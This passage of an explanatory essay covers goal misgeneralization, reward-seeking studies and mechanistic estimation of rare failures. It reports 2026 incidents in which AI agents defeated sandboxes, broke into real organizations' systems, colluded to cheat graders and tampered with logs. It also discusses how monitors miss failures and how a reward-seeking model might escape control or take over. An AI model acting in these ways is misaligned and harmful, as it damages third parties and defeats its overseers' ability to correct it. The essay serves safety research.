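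The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent. But by the same arithmetic, an agent that loses more than g on every separating level loses more than αg on average in training, so training rules it out once αg is at least ε. Separating levels can therefore matter even when they are very rare, provided that training is precise enough to detect the loss they cause.

A second way to protect the true goal is to train more often on levels where the goal and the proxy call for different behavior. An agent's *regret* on a level is the gap between its score and the best achievable score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose *minimax regret* training, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent is trained to keep that maximum low. If the mouse heads for the corner instead of the cheese, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is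 elsewhere, so developers don't need to know in advance which proxy the mouse has learned.

Their second theorem states that any agent within ε of the best possible result under this procedure will also be within ε of the best score in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment brings. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret on any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. An adversary that minimized the agent's score instead of maximizing its regret might pick levels where no agent could do well, which teach nothing, and they show that training against such an adversary can still permit goal misgeneralization.

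In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly generated levels produced agents that pursued the proxy. Existing methods that approximate minimax regret were more robust, especially the more advanced ones, but none was fully reliable because they did not always find a minimax solution.

The guarantee covers any change in the mix of levels, but only for levels that the developers can already generate. In the payments example, the adversary could present unchecked invoices only if the training simulator could produce them. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, where developers have the least experience of getting it right.

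### Good behavior in chats, bad behavior in agent tasks

Language models have a similar problem when developers train them in one kind of setting and use them in another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic on *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such hacks, partly through synthetic documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to hack them, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the hacks.

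The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterward it behaved well in chat-like evaluations but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. A developer who had estimated the failure rate from chats would have underestimated it for agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the misbehavior.

The original hacking is not goal misgeneralization, because the reward favored it. The gap between chats and agent tasks is a failure of generalization, but what failed to generalize is unclear. The model may have kept a bad goal and learned only that chats were a poor place to act on it. Or it may have had separate habits for chats and agent tasks, and safety training replaced only the chat habits.

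Later work gives some support to the habit explanation. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned hacks tied to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues had given their model documents about hacking before reinforcement learning, which may partly explain the different result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute looked for broader misalignment outside a company's production environments. They found some, but it was rare. They also tested *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to associate hacking with bad intent. They agreed with a reader that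 the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from those trials.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models in terms of *cognitive patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, so a model may contain many of them without having one overall goal. On this account, chat training could leave a pattern unchanged if only agent tasks activate it.

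The two explanations call for different tests. If habits are responsible, developers need to test behavior in every important context, because good behavior in one is weak evidence of good behavior in another. They could try to identify the goal, if there is one, and predict where it will conflict with the intended one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Reward-seeking* is a wrong goal that has received particular attention in 2026. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. Meinke distinguishes this from reward hacking. The spinning boat hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model might also consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that the grader would probably notice, and write honest code. That model is seeking reward without hacking, and its output looks exactly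 as its developers intended.

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically. Reward-seeking can therefore fit the training data as well as "go right" fitted CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. The documents described what the grader and another authority preferred, with the preferences reversed between the two copies. A model that cares only about the task or its developers should not follow the grader's supposed preferences, so a large difference between the copies' behavior in the direction of those preferences indicates reward-seeking.

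The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its prompt as a test. The models came from different points in a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor. It broke the promise at the following rates.

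| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the rates. Both sets of documents greatly lowered the earlier version's rate, perhaps because any discussion of honesty made promises more prominent. The documents about finishing barely changed the later version's rate. The later version often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning, and sometimes acknowledged the conflict with its developers' wishes before choosing to satisfy the grader.

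The tendency also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which of two ways to write a loop. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did. The versions differed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so reinforcement learning had probably not simply made the model more suggestible.

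A habit tied to the context cannot easily explain these results, because both copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned about the authorities' preferences. This is the clearest evidence among the language-model studies that behavior depended on something like a goal. However, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular input distribution, since a model may reason about graders in agent tasks but not in ordinary chats. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, and the second kind could be deceptively aligned.

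The finding may not extend to other training runs. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues did find a large effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Training it to hack rewards increased its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Because that version was trained specifically to cheat, the result does not show how often ordinary training produces reward-seekers.

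### Why more varied training may favor seeking reward

The usual remedy for a proxy is to add training cases where it fails, such as levels with the coin in a new place. This remedy can fail against reward-seeking, because every training environment has a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores well in all of them. An equivalent of the moved coin would have to be a case where the grader rewards the behavior the developers want but the model expects it to reward something else.

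More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, with total compute fixed, more varied training will favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

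Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training episodes, split evenly among its environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced in 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced in only 100. The strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do it" can be reinforced in all 100,000 episodes either way, so adding environments weakens the narrower tricks but not this strategy.

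*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold reduction in its initial frequency multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies related mathematics, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in a small experiment. The equation divides the change in a trait's average level into a *selection* term, which reflects how strongly the trait correlates with reward, and a *transmission* term, which reflects changes in the trait itself as it is passed on. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked patterns in its internal activity. A pattern's initial correlation with correct answers was associated with whether it became more or less common,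 although the size and timing of the changes varied. The experiment supports the general account of selection, but it did not vary the number of environments.

The o3 results also compare only earlier and later versions from one training run, so they show an effect of more training but don't test the prediction about task variety. The later versions may have changed for other reasons. A direct test would train several copies of a model with the same amount of compute but different numbers of environments, then measure reward-seeking in each.

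Doing what the developers intend would also earn reward in every environment with an accurate grader, so varied training environments should favor it over narrow tricks, just as they should favor reward-seeking. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, and there training rewards the model that follows the grader. The prediction is therefore most worrying for developers who add many environments quickly and check their graders poorly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would fit training equally well, and that these motivations are far from certain to arise.

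A developer who varies the tasks in an input distribution will expose a proxy such as "go right", because some tasks will have the coin on the left. But a reward-seeker passes all of those tasks and may fail only when its grader is absent, mistaken or no longer able to affect it. Højmark and colleagues expect its behavior to be least reliable in those conditions. They can arise in deployment without anyone planning them, for instance when a company gives an agent work that nobody has time to check.

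## Whether a change in circumstances can lead to catastrophe without deception

A reward-seeker that cheats once nobody is checking its work has done something bad, but not necessarily anything catastrophic. Getting from ordinary misbehavior to catastrophe without deception takes an argument with four premises:

1. Tests leave open which of several goals a model has learned.
2. In use, the model will meet inputs on which those goals call for different actions.
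3. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal on those inputs will do catastrophic harm, rather than merely some harm.
4. The harm will come before anyone can correct the model.

CoinRun and similar experiments have established the first premise. The other premises depend on how people use AI systems as well as how they train them. "Without deception" here means that the model did not fake good behavior in testing so that it could misbehave later. It might still hide what it has done once its circumstances have changed.

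### Agents with access that nobody planned

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which agents went beyond their instructions under conditions their developers had not foreseen. The mildest involved a model OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), researchers told it to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

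The model may have chosen GitHub by mistake, since its instructions conflicted and OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. But forgetting instructions does not explain why it spent an hour defeating a barrier. The changed circumstance was the model's own persistence. If earlier models disregarded restrictions in the same way, they gave up too soon for it to matter.

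The most serious case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. An inquiry by Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluation organization, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 had joined the attack (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

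OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI adds that the board took the models outside the distribution they typically trained on.

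However, the agents' wrong goal predated the incident. In training, models had sometimes earned rewards for copying hidden answers or probing the systems around them, and both behaviors became more common as training went on. Because the reward itself was wrong in those tasks, this is only partly a case of goal misgeneralization. The agents' false belief that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats also contributed to the attack, since their most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick the scorer. But that belief would not have led them to attack anyone if they had been trying to solve the tasks honestly.

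Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises asked Claude models to break into a fictional target and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, arguably with reason, that everything they reached was part of the exercise.

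In September, Anthropic (2026) revised that account and added a fourth incident. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly.

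Plain error better explains the behavior of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, though Anthropic considers that behavior reckless too. The model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so the accidental connection was not essential to this kind of behavior. The tendency also extends beyond two companies' models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the institute found all five leading models it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, at rates of 8% to 14%.

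As in the payment-authority example, failures were rare overall because the condition that made them likely was rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had breached real systems, or about one in 23,500. The company later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two rates cover different mixes of models, but the difference is very large. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

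All of these cases arose in testing or limited internal use. In the break-ins, the models had instructions to attack something and lacked the safeguards of released products. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions that it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also shows how much a failure rate can depend on a model's surroundings. The incidents still support the premise that models will encounter inputs on which the goals call for different actions, because both companies tried to control what their models could reach and failed.

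### Knowing what the developers meant

A capable model may be able to work out what its developers intended, even if its training didn't make this clear. The CoinRun agent had no way to learn that the coin mattered, but a language model trained on a great deal of text about invoices and fraud should be able to infer that a bank doesn't want to pay a swindler. If training teaches models to act on such inferences, misgeneralized goals could become less common as models become more capable.

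The incidents give this objection some support. Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorization, and Mythos 5 stopped when it could no longer doubt that the internet was real. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack without prompting when it realized its target was real. But when researchers reran that model from points in its transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

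The same incidents show that understanding an intention does not guarantee acting on it. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because its computers gave the year as 2026. OpenAI's o3 also sometimes understood the intention but did not act on it. Inferring the intention helps only if the model also prioritizes it and judges its situation correctly, and an unplanned shift makes misjudgment more likely.

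### Between accident and deception

None of these incidents was a catastrophe in ARC's sense. Mark Xu, who wrote ARC's essay on tail risk, uses the claim that catastrophic actions are too complex to take by accident to make estimation easier. If a benign model almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, an estimator can skip calculating its accident rate and only has to detect that there are conditions under which a model might deliberately act catastrophically.

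Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 correct steps in a row. A system that acts at random, with a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right, completes all 20 with a probability of 0.1^20, or one in 10^20. A system that chooses each step to advance some goal, and gets each one right 95% of the time, completes them with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. An accident is therefore practically impossible, but the goal-directed system still has a good chance of success. Its chance is the same whether or not it ever hid its goal.

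Mythos 5's attack required several steps of this kind. It needed an account to publish its software and an email address to open the account, and it tried several ways of getting an address before it succeeded. Random errors could hardly have produced that sequence. But Anthropic found no sign that the model had goals beyond its assigned task or had tried to conceal its actions.

A system can competently pursue a wrong goal that it never hid, which is a third case between accident and deception. Xu's argument rules out catastrophe from random error, but not from a system like this. The sphere-following agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale example.

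The third case makes a catastrophe without deception possible, but not necessarily likely, because the wrong goal must call for an act of catastrophic scale and the system must be able to carry it out. An agent that pays fraudulent invoices for one bank causes a loss, but the same agent might cause a financial crisis if it handled payments for most large banks. The harm here is a side effect, and its size depends on how much the agent controls.

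A model could also cause harm as a means to its goal. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* that nothing conceptually surprising would have to happen to get from a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government. Similar behavior in smarter models would be enough. A model that seeks reward and avoids penalties might escape human control so that it could cheat without being penalized. It would then have a reason to stop its developers from noticing, since they would try to regain control and retrain it.

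There are also reasons to doubt such a smooth progression. Christiano himself thinks current systems are fixated on their immediate task and would take over only if that helped them complete it, which it would not for most tasks. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cautions that flaws in training might make a model sometimes lie, cheat or seek unauthorized access without making it try to take over the world as soon as it can.

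He argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that, for safety, a model's motives need only lead it to reject harmful options in the dangerous situations it actually meets. An agent with the wrong view of which invoices to pay could therefore be safe if it also firmly refused to evade its owners' control. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests some such refusal, but its earlier behavior shows that a model can reason its way around one.

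Christiano's route to a takeover also involves deception, because a model that wants to keep its developers from noticing an escape has to conceal something. But it might start to do so only when an escape becomes possible, having planned nothing during testing. The Hugging Face agents tried to fool the automatic scorer and tampered with some logs, but according to Greenblatt they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A model like this could therefore become deceptive after an unplanned shift without ever having been deceptively aligned.

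The third premise is plausible for a system that controls a great deal, but no incident has demonstrated it. In the 2026 cases, systems pursued a wrong goal over many steps, but the harm fell far short of catastrophe.

### Whether correction would come in time

The claim that harm would come before correction is the weakest of the four premises. Without deception, developers have a better chance of seeing problems early. Most changes in a model's circumstances are also gradual. A bank, for example, can let an agent pay small bills before large ones, catch the first fraudulent invoice it pays, and have the agent retrained.

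OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model. Only a limited group inside the company was using it when researchers noticed failures their existing tests had missed. They paused access and turned the failures into new tests. They also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When they replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

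Anthropic also has some evidence of improvement. In its simulations of the incidents, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, which is still high but much lower than Mythos 5's 80% in the exercise with no permitted solution.

A gradual change can still have a sudden effect. OpenAI's models became more persistent with each new model, but its sandbox held until one was persistent enough to find the gap. Other changes have no intermediate stages, as with Anthropic's models, which were either connected to the internet or not.

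Slow change can also weaken people's ability to correct automated systems. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes systems that pursue what people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. For a while, people notice the difference and improve the measures. As the world becomes more complex, they need automated help to make these improvements, and the systems that help them also pursue easily measured goals. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

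Even if an honest system doesn't hide its failures, someone still has to look for them. The model concealed nothing in the fourth Anthropic incident, which happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August because an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Openness helps more once someone looks, because investigators can read much of the model's reasoning. An openly mistaken goal may also be simpler to fix. Young suggests that more varied training data or clearer communication might correct it, whereas a deceptive goal calls for unpredictable checks or continuous monitoring.

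Retraining an honest reward-seeker could make it deceptive. *Returning to ARC* warns that penalizing bad behavior may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid penalties. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

Correction also cannot undo what a model has already done. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no harm, but a developer who waits for a first catastrophe before retraining a model will be too late to prevent it.

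### The step from safe options to dangerous ones

Carlsmith calls an input "dangerous" if it gives an AI system a real option to escape human control or do comparable harm. Developers cannot test whether a model would refuse that option without risking that the model takes it, so they have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that its good behavior carries over. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives.

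He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People trust friends who have never had an opportunity to kill them, and engineers landed astronauts on the moon without a full rehearsal of the landing. He also thinks the step is much easier without deception. If a model isn't trying to hide how it will change, developers can study similar changes among safe inputs. For example, a bank could raise an agent's payment limit in stages and check at each stage whether the agent's behavior changed.

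But developers cannot create every relevant change in advance. Carlsmith's examples include a large increase in the model's own intelligence and a world in which someone has cured cancer. As models become more capable, they have dangerous options in more situations, so developers can safely test fewer of them. Each move into a new set of dangerous situations is also another first attempt, although earlier successes are evidence that the developer's approach works.

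Even an honest model may behave differently in a simulated test than in a real situation. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might behave better when the consequences are real, or they might wrongly decide that a real situation is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

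### When many systems fail together

Developers commonly rely on several safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the value of this approach depends on how correlated the safeguards' failures are. Three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time all fail together once in a million cases. Suppose instead that a shock occurs in one case in 1,000, and that during a shock each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing. All three then fail in one shock out of eight. Shocks alone therefore cause a joint failure in one case in 8,000, which is 125 times the rate for independent safeguards, even if each safeguard still fails only 1% of the time overall.

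A safeguard can fail along with the model it monitors, even when the model doesn't intend to defeat it. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught the original incidents. The monitor would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Copies of a model can also fail together because they have the same weights. For example, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs.

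*What failure looks like* extends this to a whole society that depends on automated systems. A conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few of the systems to misbehave. Their failures increase the disruption, which moves other systems further from their training conditions, and those begin to fail too. Frightened people make matters worse as the institutions around them stop working. Testing each system separately would not expose this danger, because the earlier failures produce the inputs that cause the later ones.

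Christiano also worries that there may be no medium-sized warnings, since people will have fixed the small failures as they arose. In that respect 2026 has been encouraging, because the break-ins were warnings of roughly that kind and both companies changed their training and monitoring in response.

In Christiano's story, many systems seek influence and have behaved well because that was the best way to gain it. When a catastrophe becomes unrecoverable, they no longer have that reason to cooperate. This is close to deceptive alignment, but the cascade of failures could happen without deception. Christiano notes that many things besides machine-learning systems break in unfamiliar conditions.

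Without influence-seeking systems, it is harder to explain why the disaster would be permanent. Christiano sees the key difference between his scenario and an ordinary accident as the powerful influence-seeking systems that remain afterward, which people probably cannot get rid of. Systems that merely had the wrong goals might not resist being switched off or retrained, but their failure could still be catastrophic if the first wave of damage killed enough people or destroyed the means of recovery.

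## What an estimate from a model's internals assumes about its inputs

Developers who cannot count on correcting a failure in time have to predict it before release. Mechanistic estimation works from the model's weights, so it might let them do this without finding an input that triggers the failure. But it still needs a description of the inputs, and every later step of the calculation depends on that description.

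Eric Neyman of ARC gives an example in which a detector requires three independent one-in-a-million properties. Testers could measure the three frequencies with about three million samples, then multiply them to get a probability of one in 10^18. Measuring that probability directly would take about 10^18 samples.

This calculation depends on the input distribution D for the three frequencies and for their independence, which ARC notes has to come from the structure of both D and the model. Suppose a new tool leaves each property as rare as before, but a single kind of document now triggers all three together. The probability of catastrophe becomes one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A developer who monitored only the three frequencies after release would not detect this change.

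After the change, the detector still flags an output only when all three properties are present, whatever the input. A developer who learns how the properties now occur together can therefore redo the calculation.

### Carrying a distribution through the layers

Real networks rarely divide neatly into three properties. ARC's essay on tail risk describes a more general method, which treats the model and the detector as one network and follows the whole distribution of inputs through it.

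The method starts by describing the inputs with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The mean of each input number and the *covariances*, which measure how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, fully determine this distribution. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights turn one Gaussian into another, whose mean and covariances are easy to calculate. The nonlinear rule makes the distribution non-Gaussian, so the method replaces the result with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariances, which is the closest one by a standard measure. It repeats this for every layer until it reaches the detector's output, without running the network on any actual input.

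An estimate from a model's internals can depend heavily on the assumed distribution of inputs. Suppose a network takes a single number and flags any input above 3. If the inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it flags 0.13% of them. With the same standard deviation, it flags 2.3% if the mean is 1, 16% if the mean is 2 and 50% if the mean is 3. Recalculating takes no new samples, so a developer who can describe a future change in the inputs in these terms can estimate its effect before it happens.

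ARC considers the layer-by-layer method fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each quantity. In ARC's example, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer recalculates it and checks that the answers match. They always do, so the network always outputs 1. But the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that the probability of outputting 1 is one half.

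An estimator that considers only activity patterns some real input could produce also can't account for a possible failure without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all N possible inputs or to output 1 on exactly one and 0 on the rest, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average output is 1/(2N), but this estimator can give a nonzero answer only by identifying the input that produces 1. ARC concludes that estimates should probably come from summary properties, such as means and covariances, that need not correspond to any actual distribution of inputs.

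Wu and Hilton's *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* starts from samples instead of a formula. They run the model on n inputs from D and record the activity in its last hidden layer, just before it scores the possible next words. They split each record into its component along one direction, chosen for its importance to the rare output, and the remainder. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated across the samples. Wu and Hilton then assume the parts are fully independent, which lets them combine the first part of any record with the second part of any other. This turns n real records into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. Sorting lets them count that share without going through every pair.

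If both parts contribute equally to an output with probability p, the method needs roughly 1/√p samples instead of 1/p. For a probability of one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If one part alone is responsible, the method has no advantage over random sampling.

Recombination can produce new combinations, but only of elements that occurred in the sampled inputs. If none of those inputs gives the banks' agent payment authority, none of the synthetic records will reflect what the agent does with that authority.

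### The 2024 starting point

Wu and Hilton tested this method on three small trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one, two and four layers. For each of eight input distributions, they chose up to 256 target *tokens* (words or word fragments) that the model rarely ranked first. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs (2^32) to establish the true probability of each target ranking first, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs (2^16), with which random sampling would almost never have found a single case.

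The distributions included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed". A program drew each token, except for a few fixed parts, independently of the others. The English distribution therefore had common words in realistic proportions but no sentences.

The table gives each method's average error. This error depends only on the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities, and a perfect estimate would score zero.

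| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to random sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the gap between output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, choosing each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, choosing tokens in combination | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

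Importance sampling outperformed Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's advantage over a constant guess was about 40% smaller in four-layer models than in one-layer models, while the better importance sampling method kept its advantage. Giving Quadratic Logit Decomposition many more samples improved it, but its performance leveled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton infer that the presumption of independence was a poor one for these models.

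They developed the methods on four of the distributions and then tested them on the other four, with similar results. This is mild evidence that the ranking of the methods does not depend on the choice of distribution, although tokens were artificially independent in all eight.

ARC still prefers methods that do not need an example of the model failing. For instance, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled string that nobody can feasibly work backward from. Importance sampling would find no input that produces a particular hash, but an estimator that treats the output as random would immediately get the probability of that hash right.

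### Matching and beating random sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a clearer standard for such methods. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling in about the same computing time. The method may need an explanation of the network's structure, which is a string of data that humans don't have to be able to read. Its length can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the network's weights. To prevent the answer from just being stored in the explanation, ARC requires the method to answer many related questions, chosen at random, from the same explanation.

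ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of zero, but 100 of the 2^n possible inputs are then checked and all give an output of 1. Random sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n because it has found no structural reason to expect the same output from the unchecked inputs.

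The principle concerns an average over a specified distribution of inputs. ARC states it for random bit strings, and suggests handling realistic inputs by placing a generative model in front of the network to turn the random bits into, say, pictures of animals. The analysis then covers both the generator and the network. But if developers built the generator from last year's data, even a perfect analysis would only describe how the network handles inputs like last year's.

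*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that achieves more than the principle requires in one simple setting, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. MLPs are plain stacks of the layers described above. The method extends the Gaussian one by tracking *cumulants*. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The calculation starts with exact knowledge of the inputs, since each has a variance of 1 and every other cumulant is zero.

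In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions outperformed random sampling that used the same amount of compute, by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width if its depth stays fixed.

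The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, the event was a neuron's value exceeding 3, and the computing budget was enough for about 5,700 random samples. The method's typical error stayed below 30% even for probabilities near one in 570,000, where an estimate from 5,700 samples is worse than guessing zero.

Deeper networks were a problem again in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest run with the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants received the weights of random networks and had to predict the average activity of each last-layer neuron under Gaussian inputs, using any method, including sampling, within a fixed amount of computation. In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box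 Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on October 17, 2026, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

One first-phase entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), shows how much a method can gain from knowing the input distribution exactly. It ran every network on the same fixed set of input points and scored 4.2 times better than the random-sampling reference on the public test networks. The points exploited the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution and used no information about the individual networks. Real text has no such symmetry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also offered a separate prize for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

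These conditions are very different from those of a trained language model reading real text. Training selects weights that work together, so assumptions that suit random weights can fail badly. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the procedure worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. They expect estimators for trained networks to need a record of the training, and they say another key challenge is handling inputs known only through examples.

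Hilton acknowledged in his talk that ARC had not demonstrated the matching sampling principle in realistic transformers. A listener suggested that real threats would involve long, complicated interactions instead of one bad input. Hilton agreed that an estimator would have to follow a model through many steps, including any programs it runs, and that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

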